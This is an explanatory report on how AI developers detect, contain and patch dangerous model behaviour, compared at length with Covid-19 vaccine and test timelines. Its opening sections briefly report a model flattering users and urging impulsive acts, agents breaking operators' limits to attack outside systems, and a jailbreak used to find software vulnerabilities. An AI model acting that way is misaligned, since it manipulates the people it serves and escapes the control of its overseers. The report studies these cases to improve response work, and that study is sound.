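# Rapid response to dangerous AI behaviour: lessons from vaccine and diagnostic platforms

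## What rapid response to dangerous AI behaviour involves

Rapid response, in AI safety, aims to find, understand and patch dangerous behaviour within days in AI systems that are already in use. Most safety work comes earlier, when companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and test them before release, but it leaves gaps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives other reasons to expect gaps. Some misuse appears only once a model is public, and outside programmers keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to tools.

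In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm. Criminals used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. In failure, the system does harm that nobody asked for. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Failure also includes AI agents breaking their operators' limits without being told to, as in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when agents attacked outside systems.

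Misuse and model failures present responders with different problems. A developer can close a misuser's account, but the misuser has a motive to come back and find a way round the new defence. When the model itself fails, nobody is trying to defeat the repair, but any user may run into the failure, and the people affected may not complain. For example, users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o in a small trial before its release seemed to like it.

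### Five stages, and a stopgap

A response has five stages. Detection means noticing a dangerous behaviour or misuse and alerting people who can act on it. Characterisation means establishing what the behaviour is, what causes it, how severe it is and which systems show it. The patch is a lasting change to the model or its safeguards that removes or blocks the behaviour. The release test is the set of checks the patch must pass before it reaches users. Distribution means getting the patch to every copy in use.

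A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, went through all five. Researchers at Amazon detected it when they found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the rest. To characterise the jailbreak, the company tried the same tasks on weaker models, both its own and its competitors', and found that many of them could spot the same vulnerabilities, so the technique gave an attacker little new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check it. For the patch, the company trained a better filter against the technique. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards.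 Distribution began on 1 July with Anthropic's own services, while customers who use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work differently and put preparation first, which means deciding what will trigger a response, who may order it and what customers will fall back on. Preparation happens before timing starts, so it is not a stage in the sense used above, but a developer that skips it will have more difficulty at every later stage.

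Containment limits harm quickly, before anyone understands the cause, and is separate from patching. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everybody on 12 June, on the government's order, well before it had a new filter to install. *AIR* (2026), a study of automated incident response for AI agents, scores the two steps separately. One measure counts the incidents in which the response software limited the damage and restored a safe state. Another counts those for which it also wrote a rule that prevents the same incident in later runs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases between December 2025 and August 2026, describes how the company's investigators first disrupt an operation and then use what they have learned to strengthen the safeguards.

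So the time to containment and the time to a distributed patch both matter. The first largely determines how much harm the behaviour does. Until the patch is distributed, everyone else has to live with the restriction, and the developer depends on a stopgap that may not hold.

### How a developer changes a deployed model

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can change it for all users at once. The model's core is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The provider runs ordinary software around them, such as accounts, standing instructions and filters. Changes to this software can take effect within minutes or hours, while changes to the parameters take much longer.

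Suspending an account is the lightest measure, and it is routine. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. A ban stops one user immediately but doesn't change the model, so it can't fix a failure in the model itself, and a determined misuser can open another account. Bans also work less well when people reach the model through somebody else's application because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, the developer may struggle to identify them.

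The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation, out of the user's sight. The provider can change it by editing a few sentences, and the change reaches every new conversation almost at once. OpenAI did this on a Sunday night in April 2025 as its first measure against the flattery. The programmer Willison (2025) published the old and new wordings side by side; the old one included an instruction to "adapt to the user’s tone and preference". But editing the prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a tendency learned in training may resurface in cases the instructions don't cover. OpenAI evidently did not regard the edit as enough, since it began to replace the whole model the next day.

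A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic retrained one for Fable 5. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter still only gets harmless requests through. This margin causes false refusals, in which the safeguard blocks harmless requests. The new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic says it also flags more innocent coding and debugging work than the previous one did. Retraining took at most 18 days, the time between the government's order and the announcement of the model's return, which also included the negotiations and outside tests.

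A classifier remains effective only if somebody maintains it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled data and then ran it on the following nine months. The detector became less accurate because providers had trained their models against the old jailbreaks, and the ones that still succeeded were of new kinds. This change was slow enough for regular retraining to keep up with it, even without new human labels each week.

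Rollback replaces a model version with an earlier one. In a company survey printed in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai said it had successfully tested a global rollback within the past year and could complete one within 12 hours. OpenAI said it could roll back rapidly and cited the GPT-4o case as evidence. That rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. The gap between the two figures may reflect the difference between a test and a real incident. Rollback also works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. It would have done little about the Fable 5 jailbreak, since Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, could find the same vulnerabilities.

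Retraining changes the model's parameters. OpenAI says its engineers usually first tune the model on a broad set of ideal responses, then have it write answers to prompts, score the answers with a variety of reward signals, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The new version then goes through automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. A developer in a hurry could presumably move faster, but rushing could introduce new problems. The flattery itself came from an update, and several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause it. When retraining succeeds, it is the most durable of the measures because the fix no longer depends on a filter or an instruction around the model.

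Withdrawal takes the model out of service altogether. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Washington time and announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 for all its customers, which it said affected hundreds of millions of people. Withdrawal contains harm more completely than any other response, but it is also the most disruptive. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, but O'Brien and colleagues note that few people had built anything on either by then. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks rely on could itself do harm. Withdrawal also doesn't fix the underlying fault, so a model restored without a patch will still have it.

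All of these measures assume that the developer still controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues consider such restrictions largely unenforceable for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Control can be divided even for hosted models. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a provider can revoke access, roll back or retrain the model, while a company that has built a product on it can disable its own application and call the provider. The paper describes present practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised", which is hard to reconcile with the more confident answers in the company survey. Both may be true, because a firm can have a tested rollback switch and still have no agreed way of working with the dozens of other firms affected by an incident.

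### Where the time goes

If the stages follow one another, the total response time is their sum:

T = t(detection) + t(characterisation) + t(patch) + t(release test) + t(distribution)

The response time, T, starts when the behaviour first occurs in use, which may be long before the developer learns of it. The bottleneck is the stage that takes up most of T.

In a hypothetical response, detection takes 12 days, characterisation 2, the patch 2, the release test 3 and distribution 1, for a total of 20. Writing the patch twice as fast would reduce the total to 19 days, and even an instant patch would only reduce it to 18. Halving detection time would reduce it to 14. Speeding up a stage can't save more than the time that stage originally took, so work on anything but the bottleneck saves little time. Shortening one stage can also make another the bottleneck. If detection took 1 day instead of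 12, the total would fall to 9 days and the release test would be the longest stage.

In practice, a response can take more or less time than the formula predicts. Testers can prepare their checks while others are still working out the cause, and this overlap makes the total shorter than the sum of the stages. A patch that fails its release test needs more work, and the second attempt adds time. Even with these complications, a team that speeds up the wrong stage gains little.

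The most attractive technical idea in this field is to build patches on a platform, a reusable technology that its makers adapt to a new threat by changing one part. In an mRNA vaccine, that part is the genetic sequence, and the rest of the product stays much the same. In a trained safety classifier, it is the set of training examples. The developer adds the new attack and keeps the model, the training method and the servers. This can require very little new material. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) retrained a classifier on machine-written variants of a single example of each jailbreak technique, and cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type more than 240-fold. Their experiment began with a known jailbreak and did not measure the time a provider needs to notice the first example among millions of conversations, or to get an updated classifier through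 release tests and into service.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* recommended that the US government apply the drills and clear division of roles from its pandemic planning to AI. Vaccines and diagnostic tests are a useful comparison for the narrower question of how long a response takes, because their history shows which stages still cause delay once design is fast. Platforms sped up design (scientists designed Covid-19 vaccines within days), but other stages, such as testing and manufacture, stayed slow.

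## Covid-19 vaccines: designed in days, tested, made and updated over months

On 11 January 2020 Chinese authorities shared the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19. Within two days, by 13 January, scientists at Moderna, an American biotechnology company, and at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had settled the design of a vaccine, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. On 18 December, 342 days after the genome was shared, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, gave the vaccine an emergency authorisation, which allows a medical product to be used in an emergency before full approval.

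Most Americans still couldn't get the vaccine, because Moderna and the other manufacturers hadn't made enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) that in March 2021 federal officials expected to have doses for every adult by the end of May. Counted to the end of May, the response took 506 days.

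| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 | 0.4% |
| First batch, up to the first human dose | 13 January to 16 March 2020 | 63 | 12.5% |
| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July 2020 | 133 | 26.3% |
| Large trial, up to its first result | 27 July to 16 November 2020 | 112 | 22.1% |
| Further follow-up and FDA review | 16 November to 18 December 2020 | 32 | 6.3% |
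| Mass supply | 18 December 2020 to 31 May 2021 | 164 | 32.4% |

The large trial's start date comes from *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies after vaccination*, and the date of its first result comes from an announcement by NIH (2020). The last row is rough because it relies on a forecast and covers Pfizer's and Janssen's vaccines as well as Moderna's. Production had also begun long before December, so the 164 days cover only the part of production that people had to wait for. The count starts with the genome, so it leaves out the time taken to detect the virus, which emerged in December 2019.

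Even with those reservations, it is clear enough that testing in people was the bottleneck. It took 245 days from the first injection to the first result of the large trial, almost half the total. Supply took about a third.

### The work behind a two-day design

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that a person's cells use to build one protein of the virus. The immune system then recognises that protein if the real virus arrives. Scientists can design a new vaccine by writing new instructions on a computer, without handling the virus.

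Vaccine designers still have to know which protein to choose, and in what shape. In coronaviruses the obvious choice is the spike protein, which the virus uses to attach to cells and enter them. The spike changes shape as it fuses with the cell, and the most useful antibodies target its earlier shape. Moderna's mRNA therefore encodes a spike locked in that shape. Scientists at NIH and several universities had worked out how to lock it some years before, while studying MERS, a related coronavirus. If they had started from nothing in January 2020, the design would presumably have taken many months of laboratory work.

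Moderna's mRNA technology also predated the pandemic. According to GAO, the Pentagon's research agency awarded the company up to $24.6 million in October 2013 to develop its mRNA platform. Moderna later made a Zika vaccine in ten months, its fastest at the time. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* describes how Graham, a vaccine researcher at NIH, wanted to find out how quickly Moderna and NIH could respond to a new virus. Moderna agreed to start a dry run as soon as the new virus's sequence appeared online. The sequence appeared over a weekend, and the company's scientists began work early on Monday.

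It took another 63 days to produce a batch fit for human use and inject the first volunteer. Moderna completed the batch on 7 February, Clinical Trials Arena reports, but shipped it to NIH only on 24 February, 42 days after the sequence was chosen (Moderna, 2020). Quality checks probably account for most of the 17 days between completion and shipment. The first injection came three weeks after shipment, so 38 of the 63 days passed after the batch was complete.

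### Waiting for participants to fall ill

Before a vaccine is released, developers test it in people in three phases. Phase 1 looks for safety problems in a small group, usually fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred. In phase 3, thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill.

Before starting phase 3, Moderna needed safety and antibody data from phase 1 participants after their second dose, a safety report from phase 2, and results in animals, according to its slides for US vaccine advisers (Moderna, 2020). Vaccinated animals had to produce antibodies that neutralise the virus, resist deliberate infection, and show no sign of enhanced disease, in which vaccination makes a later infection worse. The two doses are 28 days apart, so the two-dose results would have taken at least a month even with faster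 paperwork.

Moderna's phase 3 trial ran at 99 sites in the United States. Researchers randomly assigned equal numbers of participants to the vaccine and the placebo. They learned whether the vaccine worked only as participants caught Covid-19 in ordinary life, because they didn't deliberately expose anyone to the virus. Such trials are event-driven, meaning the main analysis depends on a set number of cases rather than a set date.

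If the two groups are the same size, the efficacy of the vaccine is

efficacy = 1 − (cases in the vaccine group ÷ cases in the placebo group)

*Review the safety of Covid-19 mRNA vaccines* reports efficacy results from the trials of both mRNA vaccines. The German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer enrolled 43,548 people. Eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19, an efficacy of 95%. Moderna enrolled 30,420 people and counted 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94.1%.

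More than 99% of the participants in each trial were therefore never counted as cases. They mattered for the safety results, but the precision of the efficacy figure depends almost entirely on the number of cases. With 170 cases, Pfizer and BioNTech could place the true efficacy between 90.3% and 97.6%, as *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports. If they had stopped at ten cases, with one in the vaccine group and nine in the placebo group, the estimate would have been 89%, but the true figure could have been anywhere from about 20% to over 99%.

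The waiting time depends on how quickly people in the trial fall ill. Suppose a trial has 15,000 people in each group, and one unvaccinated person in 1,000 falls ill each week. The placebo group then has 15 cases a week, and the vaccinated group averages less than one if the vaccine has 95% efficacy. The trial reaches 150 cases in just under ten weeks. If only one unvaccinated person in 10,000 falls ill each week, the same trial takes about 95 weeks.

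Sponsors can shorten the wait by enrolling more people, but enrolment also takes time. Pfizer and BioNTech raised their target from 30,000 to 44,000. According to *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*, the companies were still assigning people to groups on 14 November, in a trial that spanned six countries. The trials finished in 2020 because the epidemic was severe that autumn, which mattered more than enrolment and was outside the sponsors' control. In a well-contained outbreak, the trials might have run for years.

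Safety follow-up also limited how quickly the trials could finish. The analyses behind the two December authorisations followed participants for a median of two months after the second dose, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). For a full licence, the FDA typically looks at six months or more, although most side effects appear within six weeks. With four weeks between Moderna's doses and two months of follow-up, such a trial takes about three months from a typical participant's first injection, however quickly cases accumulate. Moderna's trial took 144 days from its start to authorisation, so about two months at most could have been saved without shortening the dosing interval or the follow-up.

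### Running steps in parallel

Vaccine development usually takes years, much of it between steps. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US health and defence departments announced in May 2020, supported six vaccine companies that tried to eliminate these gaps. GAO found that the companies had generally followed the traditional sequence, but had overlapped steps and shortened the timing. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing phase 1. One said that reviewing its phase 2 data before starting phase 3 would normally take six months, but this time took three weeks.

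The platforms helped with testing as well as design. At least half the companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines built on the same platform. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies of its platform, none of which had raised a safety concern, and it saw no need for new ones specific to Covid-19. Such evidence applies to a new vaccine because most of the product is unchanged. Companies still needed phase 3 trials to test efficacy, which depends on the new virus and on the one part of the vaccine that is different.

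The expensive overlap was between manufacturing and trials. Companies normally wait for good trial results before producing a vaccine on a large scale, because they must throw the doses away if it fails. In 2020 the companies produced doses during the trials, and the US government took on much of the financial risk. Between March and November it awarded an estimated $12.8 billion for development and an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO.

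Terms varied considerably between companies. Moderna received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development, then a contract in August for 100 million doses at $12.25 each. The Department of Defense paid Moderna in instalments as it met production milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorised the vaccine, and added $3 a dose if authorisation came by the end of January 2021. Pfizer took no development money. It agreed to deliver 100 million doses at $19.50 each and to receive payment only after authorisation. Pfizer's vaccine was authorised on 11 December, a week before Moderna's, which suggests that a very large company may need a guaranteed buyer more than cash in advance. A smaller company like Moderna could hardly have financed production on those terms.

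Because doses were already waiting, health workers gave the first injections on 14 December, three days after the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine. But ordering early also left the government with contracts for vaccines it could not use. By April 2021 it had arranged to buy 1.2 billion doses, 500 million of them from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had an authorisation yet. Officials had spread the contracts over six companies because they expected some to fail, so the unused contracts can be seen as insurance rather than waste.

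### Making and filling hundreds of millions of doses

Parallel production brought forward the first doses but did not produce enough of them. Operation Warp Speed had aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. GAO found that companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January, or 32% of the 200 million due by the end of March. They released an average of 8 million a week from December to mid-February, then 24 million a week between 22 February and 29 March, which brought the total to 226 million.

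Manufacturers make a vaccine in bulk, then seal it in sterile containers at the same plant or another, a step called fill-finish. Pfizer did both steps itself for the US market, while Moderna relied on Lonza for the bulk vaccine and on Baxter and Catalent for filling. Before the pandemic, most of the world's vaccine plants were already making other products. Three industry groups told GAO that filling plants in particular were scarce, so a company could have more bulk vaccine than it could bottle. Catalent and Pfizer each added filling lines, and the US Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at several sites.

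Materials were also scarce. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had usually been ready to ship within a week, and it had trouble getting disposable reactor bags, reagents and certain chemicals. The government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders at the front of a supplier's queue, and by December 2020 it had given priority to 18 supply contracts. This helped the vaccine makers, but by the following spring officials reported that the priority orders were starting to crowd out makers of other essential medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Priority orders also couldn't solve every shortage. A fire at an American plant delayed one raw material by 4 to 10 weeks, and an explosion abroad forced another supplier to move production to a different country.

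When a company brings in a second manufacturer, it has to teach that manufacturer's staff to run the process and show that they get the same product. This technology transfer can take longer than an emergency allows. Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary behind the third authorised vaccine, brought in Merck as a partner, but Merck's plants were not yet running in March 2021 and were not going to contribute to Janssen's first 100 million doses. In five of its six agreements, the government had also negotiated a right to have another manufacturer make the vaccine if the original company stopped production. Officials told GAO that they might never find this right worth using, because of the time and money the transfer would take.

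The worst failure occurred at a plant in Baltimore run by Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor that made bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. The company was short of quality control staff, and the Department of Defense lent it some. They were due to leave in mid-February 2021, but the department extended their stay to mid-April because Emergent was still hiring. In March, news broke that ingredients of AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Janssen's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Production stopped in April and did not resume until the summer. Congressional investigators later estimated that quality failures at Emergent had wasted nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine, more than Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen together had released in the United States by the end of March 2021.

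None of those doses reached patients, so the checks on finished batches worked. But the loss shows a danger of expanding quickly. The government had paid for capacity in advance, and the plant had the equipment but too few trained people to keep two products apart.

After doses passed every check, delivering them took more time. By 27 March the government had distributed 180.6 million doses and clinics had reported giving 147.8 million. Some of the difference was due to late records, as clinics had up to 72 hours to enter each injection. State officials also complained that they didn't know how many doses would arrive or when, which made it hard to book staff and patients. Bad weather in February held up about 6 million doses. These delays were short compared with the trials, but delivery can be the main delay when doses exist before the outbreak, as with mpox.

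### Updating the vaccine for Omicron and after

Fast updating was supposed to be a major advantage of mRNA vaccines. Omicron was the first variant for which regulators authorised an updated mRNA vaccine. South African scientists reported the variant to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November 2021. The British regulator approved the first Omicron vaccine, made by Moderna, on 15 August 2022, 264 days later. It combined the original sequence with one from BA.1, the first widespread form of Omicron. The FDA authorised Moderna's and Pfizer-BioNTech's Omicron vaccines on 31 August, 280 days after the report to the WHO. The update therefore took more than three-quarters as long as the original vaccine had taken from genome to authorisation, even though the factories were already built and the platform had been proven in hundreds of millions of people.

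In February 2021, nine months before Omicron, the FDA published advice for companies that wanted to change an authorised vaccine to match a variant, according to GAO. Companies could vaccinate a much smaller group than in the original efficacy trial and measure whether the group's antibodies neutralised the variant about as well as the original vaccine's antibodies neutralised the original virus. This meant they did not have to repeat the large trial or wait for participants to become infected.

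Antibody levels are only a stand-in for protection, but data from the large trials strengthened the case for relying on them. *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies after vaccination* describes how researchers measured antibody levels in blood taken from Moderna's phase 3 participants on day 57 and compared them with who later fell ill. A measurement that predicts protection in this way is called a correlate of protection. By strengthening the case for using antibody levels, the slow trial of 2020 made later tests faster.

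But a small trial still takes months, because researchers must recruit people, inject them, wait for an immune response and analyse the blood. Meanwhile, Omicron kept changing. When Moderna took its BA.1 combination to the FDA's advisers on 28 June 2022 (Moderna, *Presentations and publications*), two newer forms, BA.4 and BA.5, were already displacing BA.1. Two days later the FDA asked companies to switch to them.

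Another human trial would have pushed the update into the winter. The FDA therefore accepted human results from the BA.1 vaccines, together with animal results for the BA.4/5 versions and evidence that the manufacturers could make them to the same standard. It authorised the updated vaccines 62 days after requesting them. Some scientists objected that the agency was relying on mice. The objection has some force, since nobody had measured how people responded to the exact product, but the human evidence came from a nearly identical vaccine made by the same process. Britain instead started with the BA.1 vaccine, which had been tested in people but matched the circulating virus less closely. A developer that retrains a safety classifier faces a similar decision about how much of the release test to repeat.

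From 2023 the FDA moved towards a yearly routine like the one for flu vaccines. Its advisers meet in May or June, the agency names a strain, and companies submit manufacturing data and mainly laboratory and animal evidence for the new version. These are the intervals between the choice of strain and the American decision:

| Year | FDA's choice of strain | Authorisation or approval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
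| 2022 | 30 June (BA.4/5) | 31 August | 62 |
| 2023 | 16 June (XBB.1.5) | 11 September | 87 |
| 2024 | 13 June (KP.2) | 22 August | 70 |
| 2025 | 22 May (LP.8.1) | 27 August | 97 |

Two to three months is much shorter than the 264 or 280 days for Omicron, but the comparison overstates the improvement because the shorter intervals begin when the FDA names a strain, while the Omicron figures begin when scientists reported the variant. XBB.1.5 was already the most common form of the virus in the United States in early 2023, so people who wanted protection against it waited most of a year. The agreed route shortened testing and review, but choosing a strain only once a year added a delay. Companies also prepared likely versions before the FDA had chosen, so they still carried some of the financial risk that the government had taken on in 2020.

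Regulators can also narrow an agreed route to approval. In 2025 the FDA limited its Covid-19 vaccine approvals to people aged 65 and over and younger people at higher risk. It said it would want placebo-controlled trials before approving further Covid-19 vaccines for healthy younger adults. This meant going back to event-driven trials for that group, and waiting for enough cases to occur.

### The 100 Days Mission

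In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to respond much better to the next pandemic. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes three targets to be met within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Regulators should have approved accurate rapid tests for use at the point of care. A first treatment should have emergency authorisation and be ready for deployment. A vaccine should have emergency authorisation, and manufacturers should be prepared to produce it at scale. The vaccine target therefore covers only the period before mass supply, which took months more in 2021.

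By 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome was published, five weeks had passed since Moderna's first volunteer received a first dose. A phase 3 trial with two doses and two months of follow-up takes about 90 days alone, which leaves ten for everything else, so nobody could meet the 100-day target by repeating the 2020 programme faster. Developers would have to do most of the work before the outbreak, by taking vaccines against related viruses through early trials and getting regulators to agree in advance on what evidence they will accept in place of a large trial. The Secretariat similarly calls the years of development between pandemics a marathon that makes the emergency sprint faster.

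The Secretariat concluded in January 2026 that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Hantaan virus, which it tracks as a representative of one dangerous virus family, has no test, treatment or vaccine approved or in human trials. H5N1 bird flu has 18 approved vaccines but no treatment approved or in human trials. Test developers struggle to get samples of the viruses they need to detect, and face different rules in different countries.

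The Secretariat's review shows the same difficulty with event-driven trials. Only one vaccine candidate moved into phase 3 over the period reviewed, and it was for mpox, which had an active outbreak. One Ebola drug trial ended early because the outbreak was waning. Correlates of protection would avoid this problem, but scientists widely accept only a few, and the Secretariat found no new use of them to support a licence in the past year.

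Falling funding is the other main reason. Spending on research into Covid-19 tests, treatments and vaccines fell by 18% in the 2024 financial year, to $1.5 billion, and spending on the other priority diseases fell by 29%. The US government was the largest funder for all but three of the diseases on the list, and among the top three for those, so its decisions affect nearly all of this research. In August 2025 its biomedical development agency, BARDA, cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. That figure was probably the most the contracts could have paid out, rather than money already committed. The United States also closed a programme for next-generation Covid-19 vaccines and a network of antiviral research centres, while Britain, France and Germany cut their own budgets for global health. According to the Secretariat, no other government has stepped in.

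The Secretariat exists to promote the mission, so it has a strong incentive to stress a lack of funds. Some of its figures are also less reliable than they appear. For example, part of the steep fall for chikungunya reflects a change in who answered the funding survey. Spending on platform technologies also rose by 21% in 2024. But the figures stop before the cuts of 2025, and the cancelled mRNA projects were in this growing area, so the current position is probably worse than these figures indicate.

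Even full funding would leave a gap, as the systems for coordinating a response and activating it quickly remain "under-tested", according to the Secretariat. Moderna and NIH had at least planned a dry run when the virus's genome was published. The Secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027, and its members have not yet agreed who will track progress after that.

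## Covid-19 tests in early 2020: the United States and South Korea

Health officials need diagnostic tests to find infected people long before a vaccine is available. These tests detect infections much as monitoring detects dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A test is quicker to develop than a vaccine because developers can check it on samples in a laboratory rather than in a large trial.

The United States and South Korea both had the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 and confirmed their first cases on 20 January. Both authorised a first test kit on 4 February, 24 days after the genome came out. But by mid-March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while American laboratories had run about 60,000 tests, according to The Japan Times (2020). Relative to population, South Korea's figure was about thirty times higher. Slow test design can't explain the gap, since both countries authorised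 their first kits on the same day.

| Date in 2020 | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Government declares a health emergency | Regional public laboratories start using a six-hour test |
| 4 February | FDA authorises the government's own kit | Regulator authorises the first commercial kit |
| 7 to 10 February | Ten laboratories report faulty kits | 47 medical institutions start testing |
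| 20 to 21 February | Only seven public health laboratories are using the kit | Testing of about 9,000 church members begins |
| 28 to 29 February | Working kits reach laboratories, and the FDA relaxes its rule | Daegu, the worst-hit city, reports a peak of 741 new cases in a day |

### The American test kit

Most early Covid-19 tests used PCR, a technique that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark the stretch to copy, and another piece, the probe, gives off light as the copies build up. PCR is a platform because scientists can test for a new virus with the same machines and method, using new primers and a new probe designed from the virus's genome.

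In the United States this job fell to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, which usually makes the first test for a new disease. According to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, CDC gave the work to a research laboratory with two or three scientists, a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no written procedures for making test kits. On 15 January the laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time.

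The laboratory's kit had three parts for detecting the virus. N1 and N2 matched only the new virus. N3 matched a region that the virus shares with related coronaviruses, so that the test would still work if the virus mutated elsewhere.

CDC had no patient samples at first, so its scientists needed synthetic viral material to check the test. Outside manufacturers couldn't start making it for at least two weeks. The scientists pressed another CDC laboratory, which was already making the primers and probes, to produce the viral material too. That laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the primers can make a test positive when no virus is present. It agreed to do both, with precautions such as separate rooms and machines.

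The FDA authorised the kit one day after receiving the complete application, and CDC began shipping it on 5 February. Each laboratory had to verify its kit before testing patients, partly by running the test on plain water, which should give no signal. On 10 February CDC told the FDA that ten public health laboratories were having trouble with N3, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022). Two days later the number was 26, and a few laboratories then reported trouble with N1 as well. These laboratories couldn't use the kits, but CDC and a few others continued testing.

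CDC scientists later found a different cause for each fault. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues sequenced the DNA from the faulty reactions (*Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, 2021). The N1 reactions contained a stretch of the viral sequence with four small changes, which matched a synthetic template that CDC had made at about the same time as the kits. The researchers concluded that the template had contaminated the bulk material while the material was in a research laboratory for quality checks.

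N3 was badly designed because its probe could stick to one of its primers. The reaction then copied the pair and gave off light even when no virus was present. In the kit from the first batch, 97% of water samples gave a false N3 signal. The rate was only 0.5 to 2% with the reagents CDC had used to validate the test before applying to the FDA, and about the same with reagents from a commercial supplier. The scientists couldn't explain why the kit was so much worse, but they found that the fault becomes more common as the reagents age. The laboratories that opened their kits in early February may therefore have seen fewer false signals.

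The FDA's review could hardly have caught either problem, because CDC made the large batch for distribution after validating a small one. CDC's own quality checks should have caught them, but staff had about four versions of the quality control instructions, and the one they used for the first batch differed from the one in the FDA application. CDC also shipped the kits before it finished checking them. The inspector general's auditors attributed much of this to poor oversight and understaffing. BuzzFeed News, which obtained internal documents, questioned CDC's early decision to blame the small laboratory and pointed to decades of neglect by Congress and the agency's leaders.

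A simple remedy was available, but finding it took over two weeks. CDC began to consider contingency plans for the existing kits on 15 February. On 26 February, after seeing CDC's data, the FDA let laboratories leave out N3 if it was the only part that failed. CDC scientists reported in *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* that positive and negative results from 2,437 specimens agreed completely with and without N3. This meant that many of the laboratories had usable kits all along. CDC distributed improved kits by 28 February, 24 days after the authorisation, so the fault doubled the time between the genome and a reliable kit.

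### The authorisation rule for other laboratories

American hospitals and universities often develop tests for their own patients, and the FDA normally did not regulate most of these tests. After the government declared a health emergency on 31 January, these laboratories needed an emergency authorisation before they could use their own Covid-19 tests. Emergency authorisation made vaccines available sooner, but it added a step for hospital laboratories.

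The FDA was willing to consider applications, but few laboratories could put one together. An applicant had to show that its test worked on samples of the virus, and most developers had little access to samples until mid to late March. In a survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General, 173 of the 226 developers that had tried to get such material said that getting it was at least somewhat challenging. CDC, by contrast, usually gets samples of a new pathogen before anyone else in the country. The application form for PCR tests was also 30 pages long until the FDA cut it to nine, and many laboratories didn't know that they could apply.

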